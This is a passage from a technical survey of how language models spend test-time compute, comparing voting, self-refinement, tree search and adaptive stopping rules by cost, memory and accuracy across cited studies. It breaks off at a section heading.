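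Independent attempts also suit batch processing, which OpenAI offers at half price for requests that can wait. A vote over 16 attempts could go into one batch for $1.64. A 20-step search would need at least 20 batches, run one after another.

### Memory

The stored keys and values take up memory on the processor for as long as a branch is live. Consider a model with 32 layers that stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each per layer, at two bytes per number. Each token takes

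$$2 \times 32 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

so a 4,500-token attempt with its prompt takes about 0.6 gigabytes. The table gives the memory at the end of generation, assuming that every branch shares the prompt.

| Method | Tokens in memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 independent attempts | 64,500 | 8.5 GB |
| Beam search keeping 4 partial solutions | 18,900 | 2.5 GB |
| Tree search that keeps every branch | 64,500 | 8.5 GB |

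Beam search needs less memory than independent attempts because it deletes the branches it drops. A search that may return to old branches has to keep them all in memory or process their text again. A separate scorer needs its own cache, which can double total memory use if the scorer is as large as the language model.

With attempts of 18,500 tokens, 16 live branches would take about 39 GB of memory. Running them in smaller groups uses less memory but takes longer. The processor also has to reread the stored vectors for every new token. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which accounting for this memory access removed much of the apparent advantage of small models under best-of-k.

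### One longer attempt, several attempts or self-refinement

The same tokens could also go to one longer attempt or to self-refinement, in which the model criticises its own solution and rewrites it. Three rounds take seven calls: the first solution, three critiques and three rewrites. If each call generates as much text as a full attempt, self-refinement uses as many output tokens as a vote over seven attempts. It uses more input tokens, because each call processes the earlier text again. It also takes about seven times as long, because each call depends on the one before, while the seven attempts can run in parallel.

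*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven methods with self-consistency using the same number of tokens. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. For each method, Mirzaei counted every generated token, including critiques, and worked out how accurate self-consistency would be with that many tokens. No method was significantly better than self-consistency in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was significantly worse, though only two of those results remained significant after a correction for all 36 tests.

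The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 7B model, which ran only some of the methods. Reflexion normally has the model check its answer and try again if it marks the answer wrong. The 1.5B model marked all its first answers correct and never retried, so Mirzaei added the version in the table, which always retries.

| Method | GSM8K | Vote with the same tokens | MATH-500 | Vote with the same tokens |
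|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of self-refinement | 88.7 | 92.3 | 66.7 | 73.0 |
| Reflexion, always retrying | 87.3 | 92.9 | 63.3 | 73.5 |
| Best-of-8, the model picks | 90.7 | 93.2 | 71.3 | 73.7 |

The differences for best-of-8 are not statistically significant. In another test, Mirzaei took the same eight attempts and compared the model's pick with the most common answer. The most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher with the two smaller models, but only 1 to 2 points higher with the 7B model. When the 7B model's pick differed from the most common answer, the pick was rarely better, but the two differed less often than with the smaller models.

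Charging for input tokens makes best-of-8 look worse. It used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, close to the 1.25 in the worked example for best-of-16, while the vote used 0.22 to 0.37.

Part of the vote's advantage comes from a limit of 1,024 tokens per call, which cut off many long solutions but rarely every attempt in a vote. On the 109 MATH-500 questions where every method and every sample gave an answer, the 7B model's best-of-8 scored 2.7 points higher than the vote, and self-refinement's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5. Those are the easier questions, so neither comparison is conclusive. The models are also small and do not reason at length.

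Yang and colleagues tested five low-priced reasoning models and counted the dollar cost of every call, including the judge's. The table gives their results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 competition maths problems, with one attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison.

| Method | Problems solved out of 60 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one attempt | 46 | $0.051 |
| Flash, two attempts and a vote | 47 | $0.098 |
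| Flash, one critique and rewrite | 48 | $0.096 |
| Flash, three attempts and a vote | 50 | $0.144 |
| Flash, three attempts and a judge | 52 | $0.176 |
| Opus 5.5, one attempt | 57 | $0.103 |

Two attempts cost about as much as one round of self-refinement and solved one problem fewer. This is weak evidence against voting, because a vote between two answers always returns the first unless the first attempt gave no answer. One attempt from Opus, the stronger model, was better than any remedy that cost as much or more. The Flash prices are DeepSeek's peak rates, and off-peak rates are about half. At off-peak rates, three attempts cost $0.072 with a vote and $0.088 with a judge, which was cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

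On programming problems, using a model as judge cost more than running tests and gave worse results. Each model wrote three programs for each of 100 problems, and running the example tests that came with the problems selected a correct program in 453 of 500 cases. When the same model acted as judge, it selected a correct program in only 376 cases, mostly because it often failed to return a usable choice. Keeping the first program whenever that happened would have raised the total to 437. Selecting by tests cost 12% to 49% less than using the judge, depending on the model.

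Whether one longer attempt is better than several depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues compared eight models' short and long attempts at AIME and GPQA problems. On easy problems, the shorter attempts were more often correct for all eight. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B got 45% of its long attempts right and 22% of its short ones, while DeepSeek-R1 got 48% of its long attempts right and 61% of its short ones. The models chose these lengths themselves, so a long attempt may mean the model was stuck. The figures do not show what would happen if a developer made a model reason for longer.

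There are few direct tests. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests agents on organising scattered information into hierarchies. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, a higher reasoning setting used 12% more tokens and lowered the score by 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error. Combining three runs tripled the tokens and changed the score by −0.2 or +0.5 points, depending on the method. Using the reference answer to pick the best of the three runs would have added 4.5 points, so better selection could have helped a little.

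Some results favour spending tokens in sequence. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), Sharma and Chopra (2025) found that a weighted vote over successive revisions beat a majority vote over independent attempts at equal compute. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), Yang, Jia and colleagues had a model review its answers to four or eight questions together, so it could compare them. This was more accurate than a vote over three samples, and the vote cost 1.3 to 6.7 times as much. The gains came mainly on tasks that call for judgement, such as detecting fraudulent sellers. In mathematics, reviewing answers together did slightly worse than reviewing them one at a time.

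### Prices of commercial parallel modes

Some companies sell a mode that uses more compute on one question, but they publish little about how it works. Google's Deep Think is the clearest case of parallel attempts. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributes its results to parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses at once. Answers usually took a few minutes. Google sold the mode as part of its AI Ultra subscription, which cost $250 a month at the time (9to5Google, 2025), but a monthly fee doesn't show what one question costs.

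OpenAI charges the same $10 and $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra in pro mode as in standard mode, but it bills for all the model work that goes into the final answer. It does not state how many attempts this involves or whether they run in parallel. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, says on its *GPT-6 Astra Pro* page that a typical request costs several times as much as a standard one.

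For earlier models, OpenAI charged a higher price per token instead. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.5 Pro at $30 and $180, six times as much. The multiple was 10 for o1 and o3 and 12 for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI does not document these multiples as numbers of attempts, though they look like it. GPT-5.6 also has a multi-agent option, which divides a task among several copies of the model instead of repeating the same attempt.

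### Cost per task on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, built a system around DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode switched off:

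1. Five copies of the model study the example pairs separately and write notes on possible rules.
2. Five more copies read all the notes, and each writes a program that applies a rule.
3. The system runs each program on the example pairs. A program that gets at least half of them right, but not all, goes back to the model for one revision.
4. The system ranks the programs by how many pairs they get right and submits the two best distinct answers.

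The last two steps amount to best-of-k with the example pairs as the verifier. A second version lets the model request new notes when its programs keep failing. Moghe and Chin tested both on the 400 public evaluation tasks:

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One answer without reasoning | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| One chain of thought | 30.0% | $0.004 |
| Notes and programs | 57.5% | $0.25 |
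| Notes and programs, with new notes on request | 67.25% | $0.62 |

The first two methods submitted one answer per task and the others submitted two, but this matters little, since notes and programs solved 54.75% of tasks with one answer. Going from one chain of thought to notes and programs cost about $0.90 per additional task solved, and then requesting new notes cost about $3.80 per additional task.

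Most of the gain came from having more sets of notes. The system never solved more than 45.5% of tasks with one set, however many programs it wrote, and the limit with two sets was 52.75%. A better selector would have added little, because ranking programs by the example pairs already achieved about 95% of what perfect selection could have with the same programs.

Earlier systems cost far more. Moghe and Chin list one from 2024 that solved 53.6% of tasks at about $29 per task with Claude Sonnet 3.5, and one from 2025 that solved 79.6% at $8.42 per task with Grok-4. The comparison is rough because those systems used different models and official ARC scores come from a separate set of hidden tasks.

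DeepSeek V3.2's input tokens cost nearly as much as its output tokens, at $0.30 and $0.38 per million. At those rates, the uncached beam search in the worked example would cost about ten times as much as best-of-16, compared with five times at GPT-6 Astra's prices.

The four methods do not include repeated sampling at equal cost. The $0.25 spent on notes and programs would buy about 60 chains of thought, so the table does not show how much of the gain from 30% to 57.5% came from the system's design and how much from the extra spending.

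## Compute spent on problems that did not need it

With a fixed budget of 16 attempts per problem, a model uses about as much compute on a problem it always solves, where one attempt would be enough, as on one it solves half the time. This waste is hard to avoid because one finished attempt does not show how likely the next is to differ. A right answer and a fluent wrong answer look alike unless something checks them, so a program that only counts votes has to keep sampling to find out whether the result will change.

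### A benchmark of 100 problems

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. The model always solves 60 of them and never solves 20. On the remaining 20, it is right 60% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. One attempt at each problem solves 60 + 20 × 0.6 = 72 on average. A majority vote over five attempts is right 68.3% of the time on those 20 problems, which raises the average score to 73.65.

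The five votes take 500 attempts instead of 100. Of the 400 extra attempts, 240 go to problems that were already right and 80 to problems that stay wrong, so 320 could not change any result. The other 80 go to the contested problems and produce the whole gain of 1.65 correct answers. That is about 242 extra attempts for each additional correct answer, compared with about 48 if the program had voted only on the contested problems.

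| How the program divides its attempts | Total attempts | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| One per problem | 100 | 72.0 |
| Five per problem | 500 | 73.7 |
| Five per contested problem, one for each of the others | 180 | 73.7 |
| 21 per contested problem, one for each of the others | 500 | 76.5 |
| 25 per problem | 2,500 | 76.9 |

However large k is, four fifths of the extra attempts go to the 80 problems whose result is fixed. A program that could recognise the contested problems would score almost as well as 25 votes on every problem, using a fifth of the attempts.

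Agreement among the first votes gives some evidence of whether a problem is contested. Five attempts always agree on a problem the model always solves, but they agree on a contested one only 8.8% of the time. They may also agree on a problem the model never solves, if it makes the same error each time. Checking for agreement takes at least two attempts, so even a program that stops voting as early as possible uses twice as much compute on easy problems as a single attempt would.

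### Stopping at the first verified success

A reliable verifier removes most of this waste, because the program can stop as soon as an attempt passes. Each further attempt takes place only if all the earlier ones failed, so with a cap of k the average number of attempts is

$$1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots + (1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}$$

With a cap of 16, this gives:

| Pass rate p | Average number of attempts | Chance of success |
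|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | over 99.99% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 99.97% |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 15% |
| 0 | 16 | 0% |

On the benchmark of 100 problems, sampling with a perfect verifier and a cap of 16 attempts per problem would take about 413 attempts instead of 1,600 and solve all 80 solvable problems. A cap of five would take about 193 attempts and solve 79.8. The vote scored 76.9 with 2,500 attempts.

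The rest of the wasted compute goes to problems the model cannot solve, which take 320 of the 413 attempts. A failed check doesn't show whether another attempt would succeed, so sampling on these problems stops only at the cap. A lower cap loses some hard problems that the model could have solved. At p = 0.1, lowering the cap from 16 attempts to five cuts the chance of success from 81% to 41%.

Running attempts one at a time and stopping at the first success saves compute but takes longer than running them in parallel. Small batches are a compromise. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.9, batches of four use four attempts instead of an average of 1.1, but the problem almost never needs a second batch.

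A verifier that accepts wrong answers can appear to save more compute than it does. If it accepts 5% of wrong attempts, the program makes about 11 attempts on average at an unsolvable problem instead of 16, but only because it often stops at a wrong answer.

### The overscaling study

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, measured how much of a fixed budget real benchmarks waste. They used four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, and six datasets: MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. For each combination of model and dataset, they proceeded as follows:

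1. Sample 256 attempts at each problem.
2. For each k up to 128, draw many random sets of k attempts and take a vote in each. The share of correct votes is the problem's accuracy at that k.
3. Find the smallest k at which the problem's accuracy peaks, which is its ideal budget.
4. Find the smallest k at which average accuracy over the whole dataset peaks, which is the best fixed budget.
5. Divide each problem's ideal budget by the best fixed budget, and average the results.

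The average is their index of overscaling. An index of 0.3 means that the problems needed, on average, 30% of the budget they received. On the benchmark of 100 problems, with a limit of five attempts each, the 20 contested problems need five attempts and the other 80 need one, so the index is (20 × 5 + 80 × 1)/500 = 0.36.

In the first version of the study, the index was at most 0.5 in all 24 combinations, so at least half the budget was redundant in each. In 11 of them it was below 0.2, so over 80% was redundant.

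To explain this, Wang and colleagues sorted problems into five types by how the vote's accuracy changes with k. The last column shows the average ideal budget for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500.

| What the attempts look like | Accuracy of the vote as k grows | Average ideal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is correct | stays at 100% | 1.0 |
| No attempt is correct | stays at 0% | 1.0 |
| Some are correct, but a wrong answer is more common | falls towards 0% | 3.1 |
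| The correct answer is the most common, but not the only one | rises towards 100% | 66.7 |
| The two leading answers are almost tied | shows no clear trend | 14.6 |

The best fixed budget depends mainly on the problems where accuracy rises or falls steadily with more attempts. In this example, going from one attempt to the number that suits the rising problems raised their average accuracy by 24 points and lowered that of the falling ones by 8. The benchmark score keeps improving with k when the rising problems gain more in total than the falling ones lose. The best fixed budget is then the one that suits the rising problems, and every other problem has to use the same number of attempts.

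A revised version of the study adds a seventh dataset and two more ways of choosing an answer, a reward model and a perfect verifier. Over 28 combinations, the index ranged from 0.06 to 0.50 for voting and from 0.03 to 0.37 for a perfect verifier. With a perfect verifier, stopping at the first success would remove much of the waste. With the reward model, the index exceeded 1 in five of the 28 combinations, reaching 4.41 for Qwen2.5-7B on AMC. There the best fixed budget was smaller than the average ideal budget, which can happen when over-optimisation makes the average score peak after a few attempts.

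No real system could save as much compute as the index suggests, because Wang and colleagues needed the correct answers to calculate the ideal budgets. Giving one attempt to a problem that the model always fails is efficient only if the system can predict the failure, and a system that could do that would do better to report failure or use another model. One attempt is also enough for an easy problem, but the system can't tell from that attempt alone that it was enough.

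The definition also favours large budgets. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. A majority of fifteen votes is right 99.6% of the time, but the definition counts further votes as necessary as long as they raise accuracy at all. Many users would stop much sooner and waste less. On the benchmark of 100 problems, the index is 0.36 with a limit of five votes and about 0.21 with a limit of 127.

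### Benchmarks that models nearly solve

When a model solves nearly every problem on the first attempt, almost all the extra compute goes to confirming answers that were already right. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with up to 15 and 20 attempts per problem. Another model call then selected the most consistent answer from the attempts.

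On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one attempt, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one. Going from one attempt to three took about 167 extra attempts for each additional correct answer, and going from three to 15 took about 3,000. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points when attempts rose from one to 20. Loo evaluated it on only 250 questions, so the gain may come from just one.

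Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 rose until about 10 attempts and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo attributes the decline to wrong attempts that add noise on problems the model already solves. But when the correct answer is the model's most common one, adding votes does not make a majority vote less reliable, so this noise should shrink as the number of attempts grows. The decline may also come from the model that chose among the answers. In the 2023 experiments on universal self-consistency, a judge model also did worse when it read 16 responses instead of eight. Because the sample is small, the decline may also be due to chance.

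Loo recommends reserving repeated sampling for problems that a model cannot reliably solve in one attempt. This is sound advice for a benchmark or a whole class of tasks, where someone can measure accuracy beforehand. It is harder to follow for a single new problem, because the program would first need an estimate of the model's reliability on it. Loo also notes that both benchmarks may be too easy for these models, so the results are weak evidence about harder tasks.

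In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) ran four newer models on 100 GSM8K problems in January 2026 and took a plain vote over one, five or 20 attempts. The last two columns compare 20 attempts with one.

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 5 | Vote over 20 | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% | 18 of 22 | 10 of 78 |
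| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 14 of 22 | 18 of 78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 2 of 2 | 2 of 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% | 12 of 19 | 10 of 81 |

DeepSeek V3.2 got the same score with 2,000 attempts as with 100. GPT-5.2 gained 12 points from four extra attempts per problem, then lost four of those points when the number of attempts quadrupled. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected 14 wrong answers but lost 18 correct ones. Some of the losses are probably problems where the first attempt was right by luck and a wrong answer was more common, so the vote chose the wrong answer, as expected from the overscaling study.

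These differences are too uncertain to rank the models. Only GPT-5.2's gain from five attempts was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and it would no longer be significant after correcting for Mehta's eight comparisons. Claude's 74.3% cannot be a share of 100 problems, so some problems may be missing from its results.

The 78% starting scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are also suspiciously low, since DeepSeek V3.2 solved 98% of the same problems. Mehta limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens and extracted answers with text patterns, taking the last number in the response if none matched. That rule would turn a cut-off solution into a wrong vote, so some of the failures may come from the test setup rather than the models' reasoning. DeepSeek's result does not have this problem because few of its first answers were wrong.

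### Near-duplicate branches in a tree

A tree search with a fixed budget also wastes compute within each problem, because it samples as many options at an obvious step as at a difficult one. Huang and colleagues found near-duplicate continuations with Llama 3.1 8B and beam search on GSM8K. Such duplicates also appeared with Qwen3-32B, with Monte Carlo tree search, and on the general-knowledge questions of StrategyQA.

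The extra compute is easiest to see on a benchmark that the model nearly solves. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B solved 98% of problems with beam search, using 3,700 tokens per problem. Monte Carlo tree search also solved 98% but used 48,450 tokens per problem, 13 times as many, and took 984 seconds instead of 82. Both searches ranked steps by the probability the model gave to its own text. With a trained process reward model, the gap narrowed to about four times. Huang and colleagues do not report results for a single attempt per problem, so beam search may also have used far more tokens than these problems required.

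Their remedy relies on one more finding. When the options at a step are similar, the continuations that follow them tend to be similar too. A program can therefore reduce the budget for a branch before it generates the branch. In their experiments, the rule worked as follows:

1. Have the model write four options for the next step.
2. Turn each option into a vector that represents its content, and compute the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of options. A low value means that the options agree.
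3. Do this for every partial solution at that level of the tree, and rescale the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. If a partial solution's value is below 0.5, keep only the two options with the highest scores from the value model, and write two next steps for each.
5. Otherwise, keep all four options and write four next steps for each.

If the search develops every option it keeps, a step where the options agree leads to four new candidates instead of 16. The value model still ranks the options, and their similarity determines only how many to develop. When a model's internal vectors are not available, Huang and colleagues use the spread of the value model's scores instead of similarity.

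They justify the rule with a bound on the number of samples needed to estimate how uncertain the model's final answer is after a given step. The same bound applies to estimating the chance of success. To estimate that chance to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

$$n \ge \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{2}{3\varepsilon}\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

samples, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the chance of success across the options. For an error of at most 0.2 with 90% probability, this gives 48 samples in the worst case, when $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and 10 when all options have the same chance. The practical rule goes from four options to two, so the mathematics supports the direction of the change but not the particular numbers.

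The argument depends on options with similar vectors having similar chances of success. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when two steps differ in a single digit or sign. In the Game of 24, for instance, "13 − 9 = 4" and "13 + 9 = 22" look similar but leave very different numbers to work with.

The table gives results for Qwen3-32B with the model's own probabilities as scores.

| Benchmark and search | Accuracy, fixed branching | Tokens, fixed branching | Accuracy, with the rule | Tokens, with the rule |
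|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, beam search | 98.0% | 3,700 | 99.0% | 2,900 |
| GSM8K, Monte Carlo tree search | 98.0% | 48,450 | 99.0% | 7,010 |
| AIME 2024, beam search | 33.3% | 33,610 | 40.0% | 24,500 |
| AIME 2024, Monte Carlo tree search | 26.7% | 62,770 | 23.3% | 43,530 |

The rule saved 86% of the tokens used by Monte Carlo tree search on the easy benchmark and 31% on the hard one. For beam search, which had less to save, it saved 22% and 27%. Huang and colleagues used the spread of the scores with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rule cut the tokens for beam search by 25% on GSM8K, 40% on MATH-500 and 48% on AIME 2024, with accuracy within a point of the original.

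Saving compute sometimes lowers accuracy slightly, as when Llama 3.1 8B with beam search fell from 89.2% to 88.0% on GSM8K. With fewer candidate steps, the search can also miss a rare correct one. If each candidate has a 5% chance of being correct, four candidates include a correct one 19% of the time, and two only 10%.

The rescaling makes the threshold relative, which limits how much compute the rule can save. When a search compares several partial solutions, the one whose options vary most always counts as uncertain and keeps its full budget, even on a problem where all the options nearly agree. On a hard problem, the partial solution whose options vary least loses half its branches, even if those options differ a good deal.

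## Deciding how many attempts each problem gets

A program can reduce this waste by setting the number of attempts separately for each problem. It can stop when more votes are unlikely to change the answer, predict a suitable number before sampling, or divide a fixed total among many problems. Each approach has to estimate where another attempt would help, and that estimate takes compute and can be wrong.

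### Stopping when no rival can catch up

Some votes cannot change the result. Suppose a vote allows k attempts, t of them have finished, and the two leading answers have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes. The leader is certain to win once

$$v_1 > v_2 + (k-t)$$

because the runner-up would still be behind if it got every remaining vote.

On the benchmark of 100 problems, a vote over five attempts can therefore stop once three agree. The 60 problems that the model always solves take 180 attempts, and the 20 it never solves take 60 if it repeats the same wrong answer. The 20 contested problems take about 4.1 attempts each, or about 81 together. The total falls from 500 attempts to about 321 without changing any answer. If the model gives a different wrong answer each time on the problems it never solves, they take all five attempts each and the total is about 361.

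*EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to nine different language models with one vote each. Voting ended after 5.84 models on average and used 44% fewer tokens, while average accuracy over five benchmarks stayed at 87.0%. The program first calls the models that have done best on similar questions, so that they agree sooner. The order makes no difference when one model makes all the attempts.

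Later attempts can tie or overturn even a unanimous vote until more than half of the k attempts are done, so this rule always saves fewer than half of them. With a limit of 25 attempts, each of the 80 settled problems on the benchmark would still need at least 13.

### Stopping when the leader is probably ahead

To save more, a program has to accept a small risk of returning a different answer from the full vote. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced a rule of this kind called Adaptive-Consistency. After every attempt, the program computes how likely it is that the leading answer is really more probable than the runner-up, and it stops when that likelihood passes 95%. The calculation ignores all other answers. Let x be the runner-up's share of the two answers' combined probability, and suppose that every x from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.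 Then

$$\Pr(\text{leader is ahead}) = \frac{(v_1+v_2+1)!}{v_1!\,v_2!}\int_0^{1/2} x^{v_2}(1-x)^{v_1}\,dx$$

For an unbroken run of n votes this equals $1-(1/2)^{n+1}$, which is 93.8% after three votes and 96.9% after four. Other cases need more votes:

| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 15 |

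Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 datasets with three models of the time. It needed an average of 3.3 times fewer attempts than a vote over a fixed number of attempts, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. With GPT-3.5, the average number of attempts fell from 40 to 10.

With a limit of 25 attempts, the rule would use about 674 attempts on the benchmark of 100 problems instead of 2,500, and the expected score would fall from 76.9 to 76.7. The 80 settled problems take four attempts each. About half of the contested problems also stop before the limit, and a tenth of those stop on the wrong answer. That error rate is above 5% because the threshold's 95% is an average over all possible splits, and a 60–40 split is closer than most.

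Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, use a rule that also allows for answers that have not appeared yet. Their title refers to the result of a vote over infinitely many attempts, which the rule tries to reproduce with few. Let P be the estimated probability that the current leader is the model's most common answer, and s the number of different answers so far. The program stops when

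$$s\,\frac{P}{1-P}$$

reaches a chosen threshold. This is approximately a Bayes factor, which measures how far the votes have raised the odds on the leader above what they would be if all s answers were equally likely to be the most common. To estimate P, the program draws 1,000 random sets of answer probabilities that fit the votes, with a small share reserved for unseen answers, and counts how often the leader comes out on top.

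With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three attempts per problem matched the accuracy of a vote over a fixed 10 attempts, and an average of about 10 matched a vote over a fixed 100. The saving in tokens was smaller because sampling stops early mostly on easy problems, which have short solutions.

A program can also stop sampling sooner by giving confident attempts more weight in the vote. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures confidence from the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. Compared with stopping on vote counts alone, this weighting cut compute for Gemma-3-27B by 41% on GSM8K and 18% on MATH, while accuracy fell by 0.4 and 0.3 points. Althoubi found that signals like this, which need no extra computation, almost never improve the choice of answer, but here they mainly determine when to stop.

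### Predicting the number before sampling

A program that checks the votes after every attempt, as Adaptive-Consistency does, cannot run all the attempts at once. *Breaking the Overscaling Curse* (2026), the first version of the overscaling study, found that Adaptive-Consistency used between 14% and 84% of the memory of a fixed vote but took 1.5 to 3.6 times as long in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. On the study's hardware, 128 simultaneous attempts took only two to three times as long as one, so running them in sequence lost more time than the skipped attempts saved. A related rule, which samples in batches and stops when a whole batch agrees, was still slower than the fixed vote in 21 of the 24 combinations.

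The study's own method, T2, chooses the number of attempts before the model writes anything:

1. The language model reads the problem, and the program takes the vector that each layer computes for the last token.
2. A small neural network for each layer turns that vector into a prediction of the problem's ideal budget.
3. The program averages the predictions and gives more weight to layers with smaller errors on test problems.
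4. The model generates that many attempts at once, and the program takes a vote.

T2 took between 37% and 82% of the time of a fixed vote and was at most 0.8 points less accurate. It was more accurate in 8 of the 24 combinations. The gains come from problems where a wrong answer leads the vote and extra votes lower accuracy. On such problems in MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B answered 19.0% correctly with T2 and 6.0% with the fixed vote.

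The predictions are rough. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B received an average of 5.4 attempts on problems it always solved and 8.2 on problems it never solved, though one attempt would have been enough in both cases. The small networks train in about 30 seconds each, but their training data requires 128 attempts at each of 5,000 problems with known answers, or 640,000 attempts per language model. The method also needs access to the model's internal vectors, so a customer of a commercial service could not use it.

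The choice of method can also depend on a problem's difficulty. In 2024, Snell and colleagues grouped problems by difficulty and chose the best strategy for each group at the same budget, as Bae (2026) recounts in *Give Up to Get More*. They acknowledged that they had not counted the compute needed to estimate difficulty.

### Dividing a fixed total

Now suppose that someone has a fixed number of attempts to spend on a set of problems, and that a problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. An attempt matters only if all earlier attempts at that problem failed. After k attempts, the next one therefore adds

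$$p(1-p)^k$$

to the expected number of solved problems. To find the pass rate at which this value is highest, set the derivative with respect to p to zero:

$$(1-p)^k - kp(1-p)^{k-1} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The first attempt helps most on the easiest problem, the second on problems where each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5, and the tenth where p = 0.1. Another attempt adds little on problems the model nearly always solves, because it probably has a correct answer already, or on nearly hopeless ones, because that attempt will probably fail too.

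Each attempt at a problem helps less than the one before, so the best division comes from always giving the next attempt to the problem where it helps most. For four problems with pass rates p of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01, the table compares this procedure with an equal split and with the common rule of giving harder problems more attempts, here in proportion to 1 − p. Attempts are listed in the same order as the pass rates.

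| Rule | Division of 16 attempts | Expected solved | Division of 64 attempts | Expected solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.25 | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 2.96 |
| Harder gets more | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 2.24 | 3, 15, 22, 24 | 3.11 |
| Best division | 2, 5, 9, 0 | 2.52 | 3, 8, 25, 28 | 3.16 |

With 16 attempts to divide among the four problems, the best split gives none to the hardest, and favouring harder problems is slightly worse than splitting equally. With 64, the three easier problems get enough attempts that the hardest becomes worth trying, and the common rule of favouring harder problems achieves about four fifths of the possible gain.

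Bae gives the general solution for a large set of problems. Write $r = -\ln(1-p)$, so that the chance of k failures in a row is $e^{-rk}$. At the best division, one more attempt is worth the same amount, λ, on every problem that gets any, which means $re^{-rk} = \lambda$. Solving for k gives

$$k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ln(r/\lambda)}{r}\right)$$

where the total budget determines λ. Problems with r below λ get nothing. Above that, the number of attempts rises with the pass rate until r = eλ (about 2.7 times λ) and then falls again. A larger budget lowers λ, which moves the peak towards harder problems.

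### When harder problems should get more

Bae tested the common rule on stored attempts, mostly from the collection that Brown and colleagues published. Every rule used the true pass rates and divided an average of 16 attempts per problem, with at least one for each problem. One rule gave each problem the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. The other divided the attempts in proportion to 1 − p, as in the table above. The last two columns show how much of the possible gain over an equal split each rule achieved.

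| Problems and model | Average pass rate | Possible gain, points | Captured by the 95% rule | Captured by 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% | −1% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% | 2% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% | 6% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% | 40% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% | 61% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% | 71% |

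The rules fail in the top rows even though they use each problem's exact difficulty. On hard problem sets, they either divide the attempts almost evenly or assign them to problems that the budget is too small to solve. How well the rules work depends on the budget relative to the difficulty. The 95% rule captured at least half of the gain when the average number of attempts times the average pass rate was 4 or more, and at most 13% when that product was 1.5 or less. None of the problem sets fell in between.

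Bae also surveyed 221 papers on dividing compute among inputs and found at least 13 that give the hardest inputs the most attempts. The count is approximate because language models did much of the classification. Many of the easier tests in those papers used budgets at which this rule is close to the best way to divide compute, which may be why its weakness did not show.

### Giving up on problems with a verifier

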